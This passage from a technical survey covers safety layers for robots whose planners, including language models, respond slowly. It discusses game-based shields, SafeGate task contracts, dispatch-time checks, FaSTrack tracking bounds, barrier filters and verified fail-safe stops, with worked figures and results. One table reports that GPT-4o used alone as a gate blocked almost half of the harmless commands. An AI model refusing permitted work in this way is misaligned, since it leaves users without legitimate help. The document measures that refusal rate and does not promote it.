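| 1 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 150.4 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 160.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 182.2 | 122.7 |

The first step of delay caused the largest drop in treasures collected, 28% with a menu of permitted actions and 18% with corrections. Robots with a menu collected more than those with corrections, presumably because they could pick the most useful permitted action, whereas a correcting shield chooses a replacement based only on safety.

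Cano Córdoba and colleagues also shielded a deliberately reckless driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The model recorded each car's distance in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million states. Each driver could accelerate, brake or coast every half second. Because this coarse grid misses detail, the model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario tested, with delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 seconds. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and switched on and off several times during one approach, because the worst case they had braked for often did not happen.

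Computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds for one step of delay, 48 for two and 167 for three. If the computation time kept growing 3.5-fold per step, computing a shield for the median latency of the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe* would take more than 10⁴⁰ seconds. The game should therefore use the delay of the fast layer's sensors, not the planner's.

In the second scenario, the car had to slow down for pedestrians, who could move one metre per half-second step. The specification never failed, but rounding errors sometimes took the game into states with no permitted action. The shield's behaviour in such states is undefined, as the thesis acknowledges. The same would happen if a child ran at 4 m/s, twice the speed in the model. A practical shield therefore also needs a fallback for states its model does not cover.

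Probabilistic shields are less cautious. They permit an action if its chance of avoiding failure is at least some fraction λ of the best chance available, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. However, small risks accumulate. The thesis gives an example in which, with λ = 0.9, the shield could permit an action that causes failure one time in ten and otherwise returns the machine to the same state. A planner that chose this action ten times in a row would have a 65% chance of failing.

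### Contracts for language-model planners

The 2026 systems for language-model planners check conditions attached to each action instead of solving a game, because nobody has a finite model of everything a household robot might be told to do. The people who write those conditions therefore have to anticipate what each action could lead to.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot plans anything. A language model first looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's situation. Software then matches each hazard to a template in a human-written library. Fixed rules then reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, defer it if critical information or a template is missing,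 and otherwise authorise it.

The templates give each authorised command a contract with three parts: invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold before particular actions; and abort conditions, which stop the robot if they become true. A verifier checks the plan symbolically against the contract. During execution, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Once the monitor has halted the robot, it rejects all further actions.

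The main test used 230 commands and covered only the decision to authorise, not the contracts. Of these commands, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous:

| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate with GPT-4o | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

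SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check commands against constraints. SafeGate's structured questions help, since GPT-4o alone was just as safe but blocked almost half of the harmless commands. Zero errors on 100 unsafe commands is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. When commands were ambiguous and the right response was to ask for more information, SafeGate asked in 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

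The decision rules are deterministic, but they can only act on hazards that the language model has listed and whose severity it has judged correctly. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts on a physical robot and report only qualitative results. A late answer from the language model only postpones the start of a task, because the monitor evaluates the contract on the current scene. But it checks only between actions. If the robot takes ten seconds to carry a hot pan across a kitchen, and an invariant forbids people within a metre of it, the monitor would not detect a child who ran up to the robot and away again during the action.

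### Checking an action at dispatch

The theorem in Huang, Wei and colleagues' *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) guarantees safety for any planner and any inference latency. Their simulated rover maintains an unoccupied base near the Moon's south pole, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its planner. A separate program, the executor, decides which of the planner's actions to dispatch.

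The executor records each fact about the base as true, false or undecided. Only measurements and a trusted initial survey can settle a fact, so the planner's beliefs and the base's inventory records do not count. An action that the rover can undo may run unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. An irreversible action may run only if all its preconditions are known to be true. If some are undecided, the executor first makes the set of measurements that would settle them with the least effort. Removing a module from a unit under power permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth to do it. The rover may try to fetch a spare from where the records place it, because if the record is wrong, it loses only time.

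The theorem states that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition. Its proof assumes that the initial survey is correct, that conclusive measurements are never wrong, and that only the rover's actions change the base, apart from a listed set of equipment readings. The executor refreshes these readings immediately before every action, and the proof assumes that nothing changes between the reading and the start of the action. The planner's latency does not appear in the proof because the executor checks the preconditions and reads the clock when it dispatches the action, however long ago the planner proposed it.

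The assumption about change is reasonable on an empty lunar base but not on a footpath, where a clear crossing may stop being clear within half a second. The robot would have to measure it again at dispatch. The theorem covers only the moment when the action starts, so a fresh measurement is not enough if the precondition is too weak. The precondition for crossing would have to be that no pedestrian is within two cells, not just that the crossing cell is empty.

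Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 randomised trials with perfect measurements, including some in which every record was false or every plan with an irreversible action contained a planted fault. The executor never started an irreversible action with a false precondition. Under a rule that allowed any action unless a precondition was known to be false, this happened in about 7% of trials. In 58 more detailed simulations with the language model, the executor withheld all 23 irreversible actions that the model or the experimenters had proposed too early.

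The proof does not cover faulty sensors, but occasional errors did little harm. On the simulated rover, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong. In the randomised trials, error rates of up to 2% caused no hazardous actions, and an error rate of 10% caused a hazardous action in 4 of 1,000 trials.

Latency can still prevent the rover from finishing its work. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds to answer, and in most missions Earth sets 925 seconds after the start, so the rover must send the request within 616.5 seconds. In one run the planner proposed the request after 723.5 seconds, and the executor stopped the mission a tenth of a second later with the module still in place. The simulation paused the mission clock during planner calls. If the clock had kept running, 38 calls at the median of 16.1 seconds each would have used almost all of the time before the deadline, and the median run on the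 harder missions needed 47 calls.

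## Keeping the fast controller close to a slow plan

Many planners choose a whole path rather than a single command. To find one quickly, they usually search with a simplified model of the machine, such as a point that can change speed instantly. A path that passes half a metre from a pillar is safe for a real drone only if the drone stays within half a metre of the path. The designer therefore needs a guaranteed limit on how far the machine can get from the reference, the moving point on the plan where the machine should be at each moment.

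### A pursuit game between two models

Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, compute this limit before the machine moves. Their method, short for Fast and Safe Tracking, uses a planning model that is simple enough to search in real time and a tracking model that describes the full machine and the wind. In a pursuit game, the tracking model chases the reference, which flees in any way the planning model allows, with the wind on its side. If r is the machine's state relative to the reference and ℓ(r) is the distance between them, the value of the game is

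V(r) = max_{p, w} min_u max_t ℓ(r(t)),

where p is the motion of the reference, w the wind and u the machine's command. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi computation like the earlier one, except that it keeps the largest distance from the reference instead of the smallest distance to the failure set. The lowest value of V over all relative states is the tracking error bound. A machine that starts in a state with this value can stay within the bound for ever.

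Real planners do not try to escape from their own machine, but the game is solved for that worst case. The bound therefore holds for every path the planner might choose, and computing it requires no map.

A one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a drone with maximum acceleration a follows a reference that can move at up to speed W and reverse instantly. In the worst case, both are travelling at speed W, with the drone behind, when the reference reverses. The drone needs 2W/a seconds to match the new velocity, during which it moves 2W²/a relative to the reference. If it was W²/a behind before the reversal, it ends up W²/a behind in the new direction, so W²/a is the smallest possible bound. For a drone with a = 5 m/s², the bound is 0.2 metres if the reference moves at up to 1 m/s, and 1.8 metres if it moves at up to 3 m/s.

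During the mission, the software widens every obstacle by the bound, and the planner keeps the reference out of them. The machine may use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but near the edge it must use the optimal pursuit command, which it looks up in a stored table.

Herbert and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with ten state variables that followed a point moving at 0.5 m/s in winds of up to 0.1 m/s. The bound was 0.81 metres in each direction. The one-dimensional formula would give only about 0.2 metres for the same tilt limit, largely because it ignores the time the quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate. The planner cannot use any gap narrower than 1.62 metres when obstacles are widened by 0.81 metres on each side, even before allowing for the quadrotor's size.

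The game for ten variables was solvable only because the model splits into three independent groups of at most four. The journal version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) took 23 hours to compute the bound for a car whose five variables cannot be split this way. For larger models, *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (2018) replaces the grid with an optimisation over polynomials, and bounds the error of an aeroplane model with eight variables. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) approximates the value function with a neural network, which scales further but gives no guarantee by itself.

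### Late plans and the sensing range

The tracking error bound does not depend on how often the planner runs, because it holds for any motion the planning model allows, including following an old path. The planner still has to update the path to avoid obstacles, because a path may cross ground that the sensors have not yet covered. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the car's first plan went straight through an obstacle that it had not yet detected, and a later plan went around it.

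The sensors must therefore detect an obstacle before the reference gets too close to it. Herbert and colleagues require a sensor range of at least twice the tracking error bound plus the distance the reference can travel in one planning step. Their quadrotor replanned every 0.1 seconds, so it needed a range of 1.67 metres, and its simulated sensor had a range of 2 metres. That would be enough for a planning step of up to 0.76 seconds. With a step of 38.6 seconds, the median latency of the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe*, the quadrotor would need a range of almost 21 metres.

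A fast program could make this condition independent of the planner. It would compare the next stretch of the old path with the newly widened obstacles and freeze the reference if they blocked the path. The planning model in the quadrotor example can stop instantly, so the real quadrotor would hover within 0.81 metres of the frozen point. The car's planning model always moves at 0.1 units per second, so it can only circle, with a radius of at least 0.067 units. Chen and colleagues note that planning models that cannot stop instantly need an additional method to remain safe.

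For some pairs of models, the game gives no finite bound on the tracking error over unlimited time, for example because the machine cannot keep up with the reference. Chen and colleagues then compute a bound that grows with time, up to a chosen horizon. A late planner does affect this tracking guarantee, because the guarantee expires when the horizon ends.

In their car simulation, each plan took 66 milliseconds on average, nearly all of the 67-millisecond time step. On a real car, any plan that took slightly longer than average would have finished too late for its step.

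### Planning at 2 hertz and control at 1,000

In FaSTrack, the planner and controller interact only through the reference and the bound. *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies* (Rosolia and Ames, 2020) designs the two layers together, each running at its own rate. The planner uses model predictive control with a linear model of the machine. At each update, it optimises a sequence of commands covering the next few seconds and sends only the first. Between updates, the controller uses barrier functions and the full nonlinear model to add fast corrections to the planner's command.

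Their theorem guarantees that the machine respects its limits at all times if the first state does and the layers meet four conditions:

- Between updates, the controller keeps the machine within its limits under any command the planner is allowed to send.
- Between updates, the controller keeps the machine within a fixed error set around the planned state.
- At every update, whichever state in the error set the machine has reached, that state is within the limits and the planner has a permitted command for it.
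- Immediately after every update, the machine is within the error set around the new planned state.

The proof is by induction. The first two conditions keep the machine safe until the next update, and the other two ensure that it can start the following interval in the same way. Rosolia and Ames meet the first two with a quadratic program with one barrier condition for the limits and another for the error set. They meet the fourth by resetting the planned state to the measured one at each update, which makes the error zero.

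For the third, the planner tightens its limits by the error that could build up over the planned steps. It also requires each plan to end in a set of states where a simple feedback rule could keep the machine indefinitely. The planner can then always build its next plan from the rest of the old one plus a step of that rule, so if it finds a plan at the start, it will find one at every update.

In one simulated test, a Segway's planner ran at 2 hertz and looked ten steps ahead, while a fast controller made corrections at 1,000 hertz. The Segway reached its target about as smoothly as it did with a nonlinear planner that ran at 100 hertz and looked 500 steps ahead. In a second test, with planning at 10 hertz, the Segway kept its lean within a limit of 0.78 radians when the fast corrections were on, but exceeded it when they were off. The corrections had no limit, so the test did not show whether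 a real motor could have supplied them.

Putting safety conditions in both layers also helped a physical robot. Matni and colleagues describe an experiment in which ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had to place its feet on stepping stones. With barrier conditions in both the planner and the controller, it missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five with the conditions only in the controller and six with them only in the planner.

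Rosolia and Ames's proof assumes that the planner computes a new plan at every update and does so instantly, so that the command sent at an update can depend on the state measured at that moment. In the 10-hertz simulation, the computation took about 0.1 seconds, the whole update period. A real Segway would have to plan each command one period ahead from a predicted state, and the error set would have to include the prediction error.

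If no new plan arrives, the controller keeps tracking the planned state, which the linear model moves forward under the last command. Suppose that command drives the planned state towards a wall, and the error set allows a deviation of 0.2 metres. Once the planned state is more than 0.2 metres beyond the wall, the controller cannot stay within the allowed deviation without crossing the wall, so its quadratic program has no solution. The planner has already computed nine further commands, enough for another 4.5 seconds at 2 hertz, but the design discards them.

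Rosolia, Singletary and Ames (2020), in *Unified Multi-Rate Control*, add a third layer that chooses goals. If a new goal is out of reach and the planner finds no valid path, it solves the problem again with the previous goal, for which they prove that a path exists. This does not protect against a late plan, since both computations have to finish at the same update. The design tolerates delay better in the top layer. Every path must end at a point where the robot can rest, so the robot could wait there if its next goal is late, provided the middle layer kept planning on time.

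### Jumps in the reference

A late plan can also cause a sudden jump in tracking error when it arrives. Suppose a planner takes five seconds and starts its new path from the position where it last observed the quadrotor. At 0.5 m/s, the quadrotor has moved 2.5 metres by then. If the controller switches to the start of the new path, the error rises from at most 0.81 metres to at least about 1.7 metres, and the bound no longer applies. The quadrotor may then fly through a widened obstacle on its way back to the reference.

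FaSTrack's pursuit game allows the reference to reverse instantly but not to jump. Chen and colleagues avoid jumps by starting each new path at the reference's current position. With a slow planner, either the planner must predict where the reference will be when the new path is ready, or the fast layer must connect the old path to the new one with a motion that the planning model allows and that stays clear of the widened obstacles.

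Many designs reduce the jumps in the controller's target. If the controller always steers towards the next planned state, its target changes abruptly at every update. Matni and colleagues suggest replacing these separate targets with a continuous path from one planned state to the next.

Another repair is to limit how far the target may move. In *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions* (Garg, Cosner and colleagues, 2021), the controller can bring the machine from anywhere within a distance d of its target to within a smaller distance c in one planning period T. Each new plan must start within c of the machine's measured state, and its next target may be at most d − c from that start. The machine is then at most c + (d − c) = d from the target, so the controller can bring it within c by the end of the period, and the same argument applies in the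 next period.

With d = 1 metre, c = 0.2 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the target may move 0.8 metres per period, or 1.6 m/s. If the planner moved the target 1.5 metres in one period, the machine could be 1.7 metres away, and the controller would not be guaranteed to catch up. This limit on the target's movement is also why Garg and colleagues need a controller that converges within a fixed time even when its commands are bounded. In their simulation, a controller whose error decayed only exponentially failed to meet the constraints.

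A planner with a period of 38.6 seconds and the same distances could move the target at only 2 centimetres per second. The fast layer can avoid this limit by dividing a long path into short steps and releasing one every half second, so that T is the fast layer's period rather than the planner's. The proof assumes a new target in every period. If none arrives, the controller keeps steering towards the last target and, under the assumptions of Garg and colleagues, can stay within c of it. A machine with momentum can do this only if it can come to rest at that target.

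### How fast tracking has to converge

A planner may also send a desired velocity instead of a path. Matni and colleagues consider a barrier filter that works on a simplified model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly. The filter turns the desired velocity into a safe one, v_safe, under which the barrier function h decays no faster than at the rate α. The real robot needs time to reach v_safe. Suppose its velocity error shrinks exponentially:

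‖q̇ − v_safe‖ ≤ M e^(−λt) E₀,

where q̇ is the robot's velocity, E₀ the initial error, λ the rate of convergence and M a constant of the controller. If K is the steepest slope of h, their theorem states that the robot stays safe for ever if λ > α and, at the start,

h ≥ K M E₀ / (λ − α).

The reason is that the velocity error can make h fall faster than the filter intended, by at most K times the error. Adding up this effect over time gives

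h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) [h(0) − K M E₀ (1 − e^(−(λ−α)t)) / (λ − α)].

If λ is greater than α, the subtracted amount never exceeds K M E₀/(λ − α), so the starting condition is enough to offset it. If λ is smaller than α, the subtracted amount grows without limit, and the right-hand side eventually becomes negative no matter how large h was at the start.

In the example of the robot and the wall, h is the clearance, and K and M are both 1. With α = 2 per second, the filter allows 2 m/s at a distance of one metre. Suppose the robot is moving at 3 m/s there, so that its initial error is 1 m/s, and the planner keeps commanding it towards the wall:

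| Convergence rate λ (per second) | Clearance the theorem requires (m) | What happens from 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | The robot never reaches the wall |
| 2.5 | 2 | It touches the wall after 1.4 seconds, at 0.03 m/s |
| 1 | None is enough | It hits the wall after 0.7 seconds, at 0.5 m/s |

The middle case satisfies λ > α but not the starting condition. A designer who cannot make the controller converge faster can reduce α, which makes the robot approach more slowly. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, a clearance of 2 metres would be enough.

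The rate λ is easy to overestimate. Suppose a motor closes the gap between its actual and commanded speed at a rate of 5 per second, and the robot starts one metre from the wall at exactly the permitted 2 m/s. The initial error is zero, and 5 is greater than 2, yet the robot touches the wall after 0.94 seconds at 0.19 m/s. The permitted speed keeps falling as the robot approaches the wall, and the motor always lags slightly behind. The theorem requires the error to shrink while v_safe is changing, so the controller has to anticipate that change as well as correct the gap.

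The theorem does not include a planning period. If the planner sends nothing new, the controller tracks the filtered version of the last desired velocity, which the filter keeps adjusting to the robot's current position. However, Matni and colleagues assume that the filter, the controller and the communication between them are fast enough. A new desired velocity can make v_safe jump, and the starting condition must then hold again with the new error. With λ = 5 and α = 2, the robot can tolerate an error of 3 m/s at one metre from the wall but only 0.6 m/s at 20 centimetres, so the fast layer should limit sudden changes more strictly as the robot nears the wall.

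### Time-scale separation

*Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) addresses a more general form of the lagging motor problem. The method divides a machine into a slow part, to which the safety limits apply, and a fast part, such as its motors. A number ε sets the time scale of the fast part, with smaller values meaning a faster response. The designer builds the barrier filter as if the fast part settled instantly.

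In the wall example, ε is the motor's time constant, the inverse of its rate. A robot that starts at the permitted speed stays clear of the wall if ε is at most 1/(4α), which is 0.125 seconds for α = 2. The motor in the last example had a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so it was too slow.

The theorem of Di Gregorio and colleagues proves that such a threshold exists for a broad class of machines, including those in which the slow part also affects the fast one. It requires the fast part to settle exponentially whenever the slow part is held still. The filter must also keep a margin η > 0:

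ḣ ≥ −α(h) + η.

This margin absorbs the error while the fast part catches up. In the proof, the threshold for ε shrinks to zero as η does, so a designer who wants a smaller margin needs faster motors. The safe starting states also depend on both parts. The machine must start with h ≥ U, where U measures how far the fast part is from settling, so it needs more clearance when its motors are far from their commanded state.

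Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated a two-jointed arm among five obstacles with ten different motor time scales. The arm respected all its limits when the motors were fast enough and violated them above a critical value of ε. In their second simulation, the fast part was the filter's optimisation algorithm, which gradually improved its command while the machine was moving. This was also safe only when the algorithm ran fast enough. The result is useful for a barrier filter whose solver cannot finish in one control cycle, but the proof treats the algorithm as a continuous process and does not give the number of iterations needed per cycle.

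The theorem uses a feedback rule instead of a periodic planner. The rule computes the command continuously from the slow part's current state, and the fast part tracks that command. A language model that takes most of a minute to respond cannot replace this rule or the optimisation algorithm. It can only supply a preference, such as a direction of travel, which the onboard rule follows when the barrier condition permits. The theorem then applies between changes of preference, as long as the rule is smooth. Each change may leave the fast part far from its new settled state, so the fast layer has to check that h ≥ U still holds before it accepts the change.

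## Attaching a verified stop to every plan

A bound on tracking error limits how far a machine strays from its path, but the path may lead towards an undetected obstacle, and the next path may be late. Many planners for cars, drones and mobile robots therefore let the machine execute a plan only if the plan ends with a manoeuvre to a resting state and a program has checked all of it, including that manoeuvre. The stop only has to work from one point on one plan, among the obstacles around the machine at the time, whereas the backup in a Simplex system has to work from every state in its recoverable region.

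### The induction

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and replaces its plan every half second. In each plan, the robot drives for half a second, covering 1 metre, then brakes for one second, covering another metre before it stops. A program therefore has to check 2 metres of path before the robot may follow the plan.

The robot begins at rest, so it already has a safe stop. While it drives the first half second of one plan, the planner works on the next, which begins at the end of that half second (the switching time). If the new plan has passed its check by then, the robot switches to it and has a new verified stop. Otherwise, the robot carries out the stop at the end of the old plan. Either way, a program has checked its path all the way to standstill, so the same argument applies to the next half second.

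*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) gives this argument for cars. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which covers planning on streets where parked vehicles or buildings block the view, still relies on it. Its proof assumes that the car starts with a safe fallback and that the software never underestimates where other road users could go.

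### What a slow planner costs

The induction does not depend on the planner's response time, because a late plan only makes the robot stop. But the robot cannot use a plan that arrives after the switching time. If a plan that starts from 2 m/s arrives 0.2 seconds late, the robot has already slowed to 1.6 m/s. The check did not cover that difference, so the robot must discard the plan and request another that starts from its current stopping path.

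A longer planning time also requires sensors with a longer range. The planner works with observations from the start of the half second, during which the robot travels 1 metre, and the new plan needs 2 metres more. The robot must therefore detect fixed obstacles 3 metres ahead. In general, if both the planning time and the driving part of each plan last τ seconds, the range is

D = 2vτ + v²/(2a).

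If people may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the range must also include the distance they cover before the robot has stopped, which is 1.5 × (2τ + v/a) metres. For the robot in the example:

| Planning time (s) | Path to check (m) | Range for fixed obstacles (m) | Range for people (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 37.5 |
| 38.6 | 78 | 155 | 273 |

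The last row uses the median latency of the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe*. A designer with a slow planner can avoid such distances by keeping the driving part short. With a five-second planner and half-second driving parts, the robot would cover its 2 metres, stand still for 3.5 seconds and set off again.

The new plan must also start from the state the robot will actually be in when it switches plans. If the robot estimates its speed at 2 m/s but is moving 5% faster, its predicted position is wrong by 5 centimetres after half a second and by half a metre after five seconds. A designer can widen the obstacles in the planner's model by the largest possible error, but needs a measured limit on that error for the full planning time. *REFINE* (2022), a planner for cars, assumes that the planner knows the future starting state.

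### Reachability-based trajectory design

Checking a real robot's path requires checking all the ground its body might touch, allowing for tracking errors. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does most of this work before the robot moves. The method, reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), chooses plans from a family with only a few parameters. For a two-wheeled Segway robot, these are a turning rate and a speed. An offline computation finds the forward reachable set, which contains every point the robot could touch under each choice of parameters.

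During the drive, the software widens each obstacle slightly and marks the widened outline with points, spaced so closely that the robot cannot get far enough between them to touch the real obstacle. The software then rules out every choice of parameters whose reachable set contains one of these points, and an optimiser picks the best of the rest. A thinner margin leaves more room to drive but needs more points, which slows the optimiser. In simulation, Kousik and colleagues used a margin of 1 millimetre, the smallest with which the optimiser consistently finished in time.

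The proof assumes an upper bound on sensing time, but it does not show that the optimiser finishes within any particular time. Instead, a timer stops the optimiser, and the robot brakes if there is no result by then. On the physical Segway, sensing and localisation took 0.2 seconds of every 0.5-second cycle, leaving 0.3 seconds for the optimiser. The timer and the brakes must also act on time. In the SOTER drone simulations, ordinary operating-system timers did not ensure this.

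The Segway takes about 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.25 m/s but travels at most 0.625 metres in that time. Driving for half a second and then stopping therefore covers at most 1.25 metres, the distance the robot would drive in one second without braking. Kousik and colleagues computed reachable sets for one second of driving and let the robot brake inside them. Sets for the full two seconds would have been up to 2.5 metres long and ruled out many harmless plans. This shortcut is valid only for fixed obstacles, because it doesn't account for when the robot reaches each point.

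They compared RTD with two common planners in 1,000 random simulated environments per robot. One builds a tree of random trajectories, and the other uses nonlinear model predictive control. The second robot was a small car-like rover on a mock road:

| Planner | Time limit (s) | Segway: reached goal (%) | Segway: crashed (%) | Rover: reached goal (%) | Rover: crashed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
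| RTD | 0.5 | 96.3 | 0 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Random tree | 0.5 | 78.2 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 0.1 |
| Predictive control | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive control | 10 | 97.0 | 0.6 | 99.6 | 0 |

In the last row, the simulated robot still moved for only half a second per plan, so the simulation in effect paused while the planner ran. The robot could also detect obstacles much further away. The same planner never reached a goal when it had to keep up with the robot, so a planner can do well in tests with a paused clock and still be useless in practice.

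The random-tree planner also tried to end each plan with braking. In one crash, the planner found no way through a gap, and the robot touched an obstacle while braking because it could not follow its old path exactly. A stop at the end of a plan therefore gives little protection unless the check accounts for tracking error.

RTD's zero crashes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulated robots had exact position data and moved according to the same equations the method used. Its tracking-error bounds are also curves fitted to simulated drives, so an unusual drive could exceed them. The physical Segway and rover avoided cardboard boxes and similar obstacles in dozens of runs at up to 1.5 m/s. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a passenger car at up to 15 m/s, in a simulator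 with detailed tyres and powertrain but only fixed obstacles. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) ends every drone plan in a stationary hover, from which the drone can land vertically.

Some robots stopped safely but never reached the goal. In one simulated room, the route planner kept sending the Segway towards a gap that RTD kept rejecting as too narrow. The physical Segway could sometimes get through such a gap after stopping, because its tracking error is smaller at low speed and it could switch to a smaller reachable set.

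### Adding the stop to somebody else's plan

RTD needs a planner that chooses from RTD's family of trajectories, which rules out most purchased planners and language models. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) is less restrictive, requiring every driving behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its intended one. A separate verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against everything other road users might do.

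*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) requires even less of the planner, whose trajectory may be unsafe or impossible to follow. It builds a candidate trajectory by simulating the machine under two controllers, one that tracks the planner's trajectory until some switching time and a backup that takes over from then on. A candidate is valid if it stays within the region the sensors have shown to be safe and ends in a set where the backup can keep the machine safe forever. *gatekeeper* commits to the valid candidate with the latest switching time. The controller always follows the last committed trajectory, so the induction is the same as before.

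Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s along a corridor and its sensors show 5 metres of free floor. It needs 1 metre to stop, so *gatekeeper* can commit to 4 metres of driving, or two seconds, before the backup takes over. The planner can send nothing during those two seconds without affecting the robot. *Gatekeeper* can also repeat its check with every new observation. If the old route continues down the corridor and the sensors keep showing 5 free metres ahead, the robot can keep following a route that is a minute old. The much shorter time that *gatekeeper* needs for its simulations then replaces the planning time in the table above. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, *gatekeeper* was 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control.

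The backup can be a maneuver other than a stop. In one simulation by Agrawal and colleagues, a drone traces the edge of a spreading wildfire, where hovering would eventually destroy the drone. Its backup is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread. They also used the method on physical quadrotors, to filter human pilots' commands in spaces the drones were mapping as they flew. They say the main limitation is that the method needs a backup controller and a matching safe set, and some machines and surroundings have neither. The proof also requires that every region the sensors report as safe really is safe.

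Model predictive shielding applies the same test to one command at a time, as the monitor did for the drone flying at a wall. It simulates the backup for a fixed number of cycles, so its running time is fairly easy to bound. The simulation must end in a state from which the backup can keep the machine safe.

A predictive safety filter uses an optimiser in place of a fixed backup. In each cycle, the optimiser searches for a sequence of commands that brings the system into a known safe set, keeping the first command as close as possible to the proposed one. It can find a stop that a fixed backup would miss, for example by steering around a box while braking, so the filter interferes less. However, the optimiser's running time is harder to bound than a fixed backup's. If it finishes late or finds nothing, the filter continues with the rest of the previous sequence, which still leads to the safe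 set.

All these methods switch late in order to interfere less. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed a fail-safe planning method for cars that uses convex optimisation. In their method, the time-to-react is how long a car can continue on its intended path and still have some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. If the robot in the corridor is 5 metres from a wall and can brake at 4 m/s² in an emergency, it can stop within half a metre, so its time-to-react is at least 2.25 seconds. The two seconds calculated with *gatekeeper* are shorter because they assume the gentler backup. A time-to-react that includes emergency braking and swerving would therefore be an unsafe deadline for a machine whose fallback can only brake gently.

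### Predicting where others could go

If other people and vehicles can move, the stop has to be safe whatever they do while the robot carries it out. Orzechowski and colleagues compute the whole region another vehicle could reach. In their tests, they assume a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s², so after t seconds the vehicle can be at most 5t² metres from where it would be at constant speed. They shrink this region by assuming that vehicles keep to their lanes and exceed the speed limit by at most 10%.

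The size of this region depends heavily on how gently the car brakes. From 9 m/s, a stop at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds, and the circle grows to a radius of 25 metres in that time. At the maximum of 8 m/s², the stop takes half as long and the radius is only 6.3 metres. A comfortable stop therefore makes more plans fail the check. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise.

The method was tested in three simulated scenes with blocked views. In one, a shipping container hid the main road from a car about to join it. When the planner considered only visible vehicles, the car drove on for 2.1 seconds before it detected another vehicle. By then, braking could not prevent a collision if that vehicle was speeding or the road was wet. When the planner assumed that a vehicle might be hidden behind the container, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If no vehicle had been hidden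 there, the car could have slowed to about 2.4 m/s and then merged. Once a car has begun to cross or join another lane, stopping may no longer be safe, so the check must instead confirm that the car can complete the manoeuvre in time.

### Not at fault

Even with correct predictions, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid every collision. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019), which extends RTD to moving obstacles, therefore proves a weaker guarantee, that the robot is never at fault if its sensors have sufficient range and its predictions contain every obstacle at every moment. Under the paper's definition, a robot is at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving.

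The software checks each plan at discrete times, so it must also prevent the robot and an obstacle from colliding between checks. If they are at least b metres apart at two consecutive checks and approach each other at no more than w m/s, they cannot collide as long as the checks are at most 2b/w seconds apart. With b = 0.1 metres and w = 3.5 m/s, the longest allowed interval is 57 milliseconds.

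Vaskov and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials on each of two robots, a Segway and a small electric vehicle. They compared RTD with a state-lattice planner, which searches a network of ready-made trajectories and also ends each plan with braking:

| Robot and planner | At-fault collisions (%) | Reached goal (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, RTD | 0 | 100 | 1.17 |
| Segway, lattice | 7.6 | 92.4 | 1.37 |
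| Electric vehicle, RTD | 0 | 90.7 | 2.18 |
| Electric vehicle, lattice | 17.2 | 77.3 | 2.87 |

The experimenters partly determined the lattice planner's collision rates by widening its obstacles only until it crashed in fewer than 10% of trials with the Segway and fewer than 20% with the vehicle. Widening them further might have prevented more crashes but reduced the planner's progress. In the tests on physical robots, the moving obstacles existed only in software, so these tests did not check whether the robots could predict how real pedestrians move.

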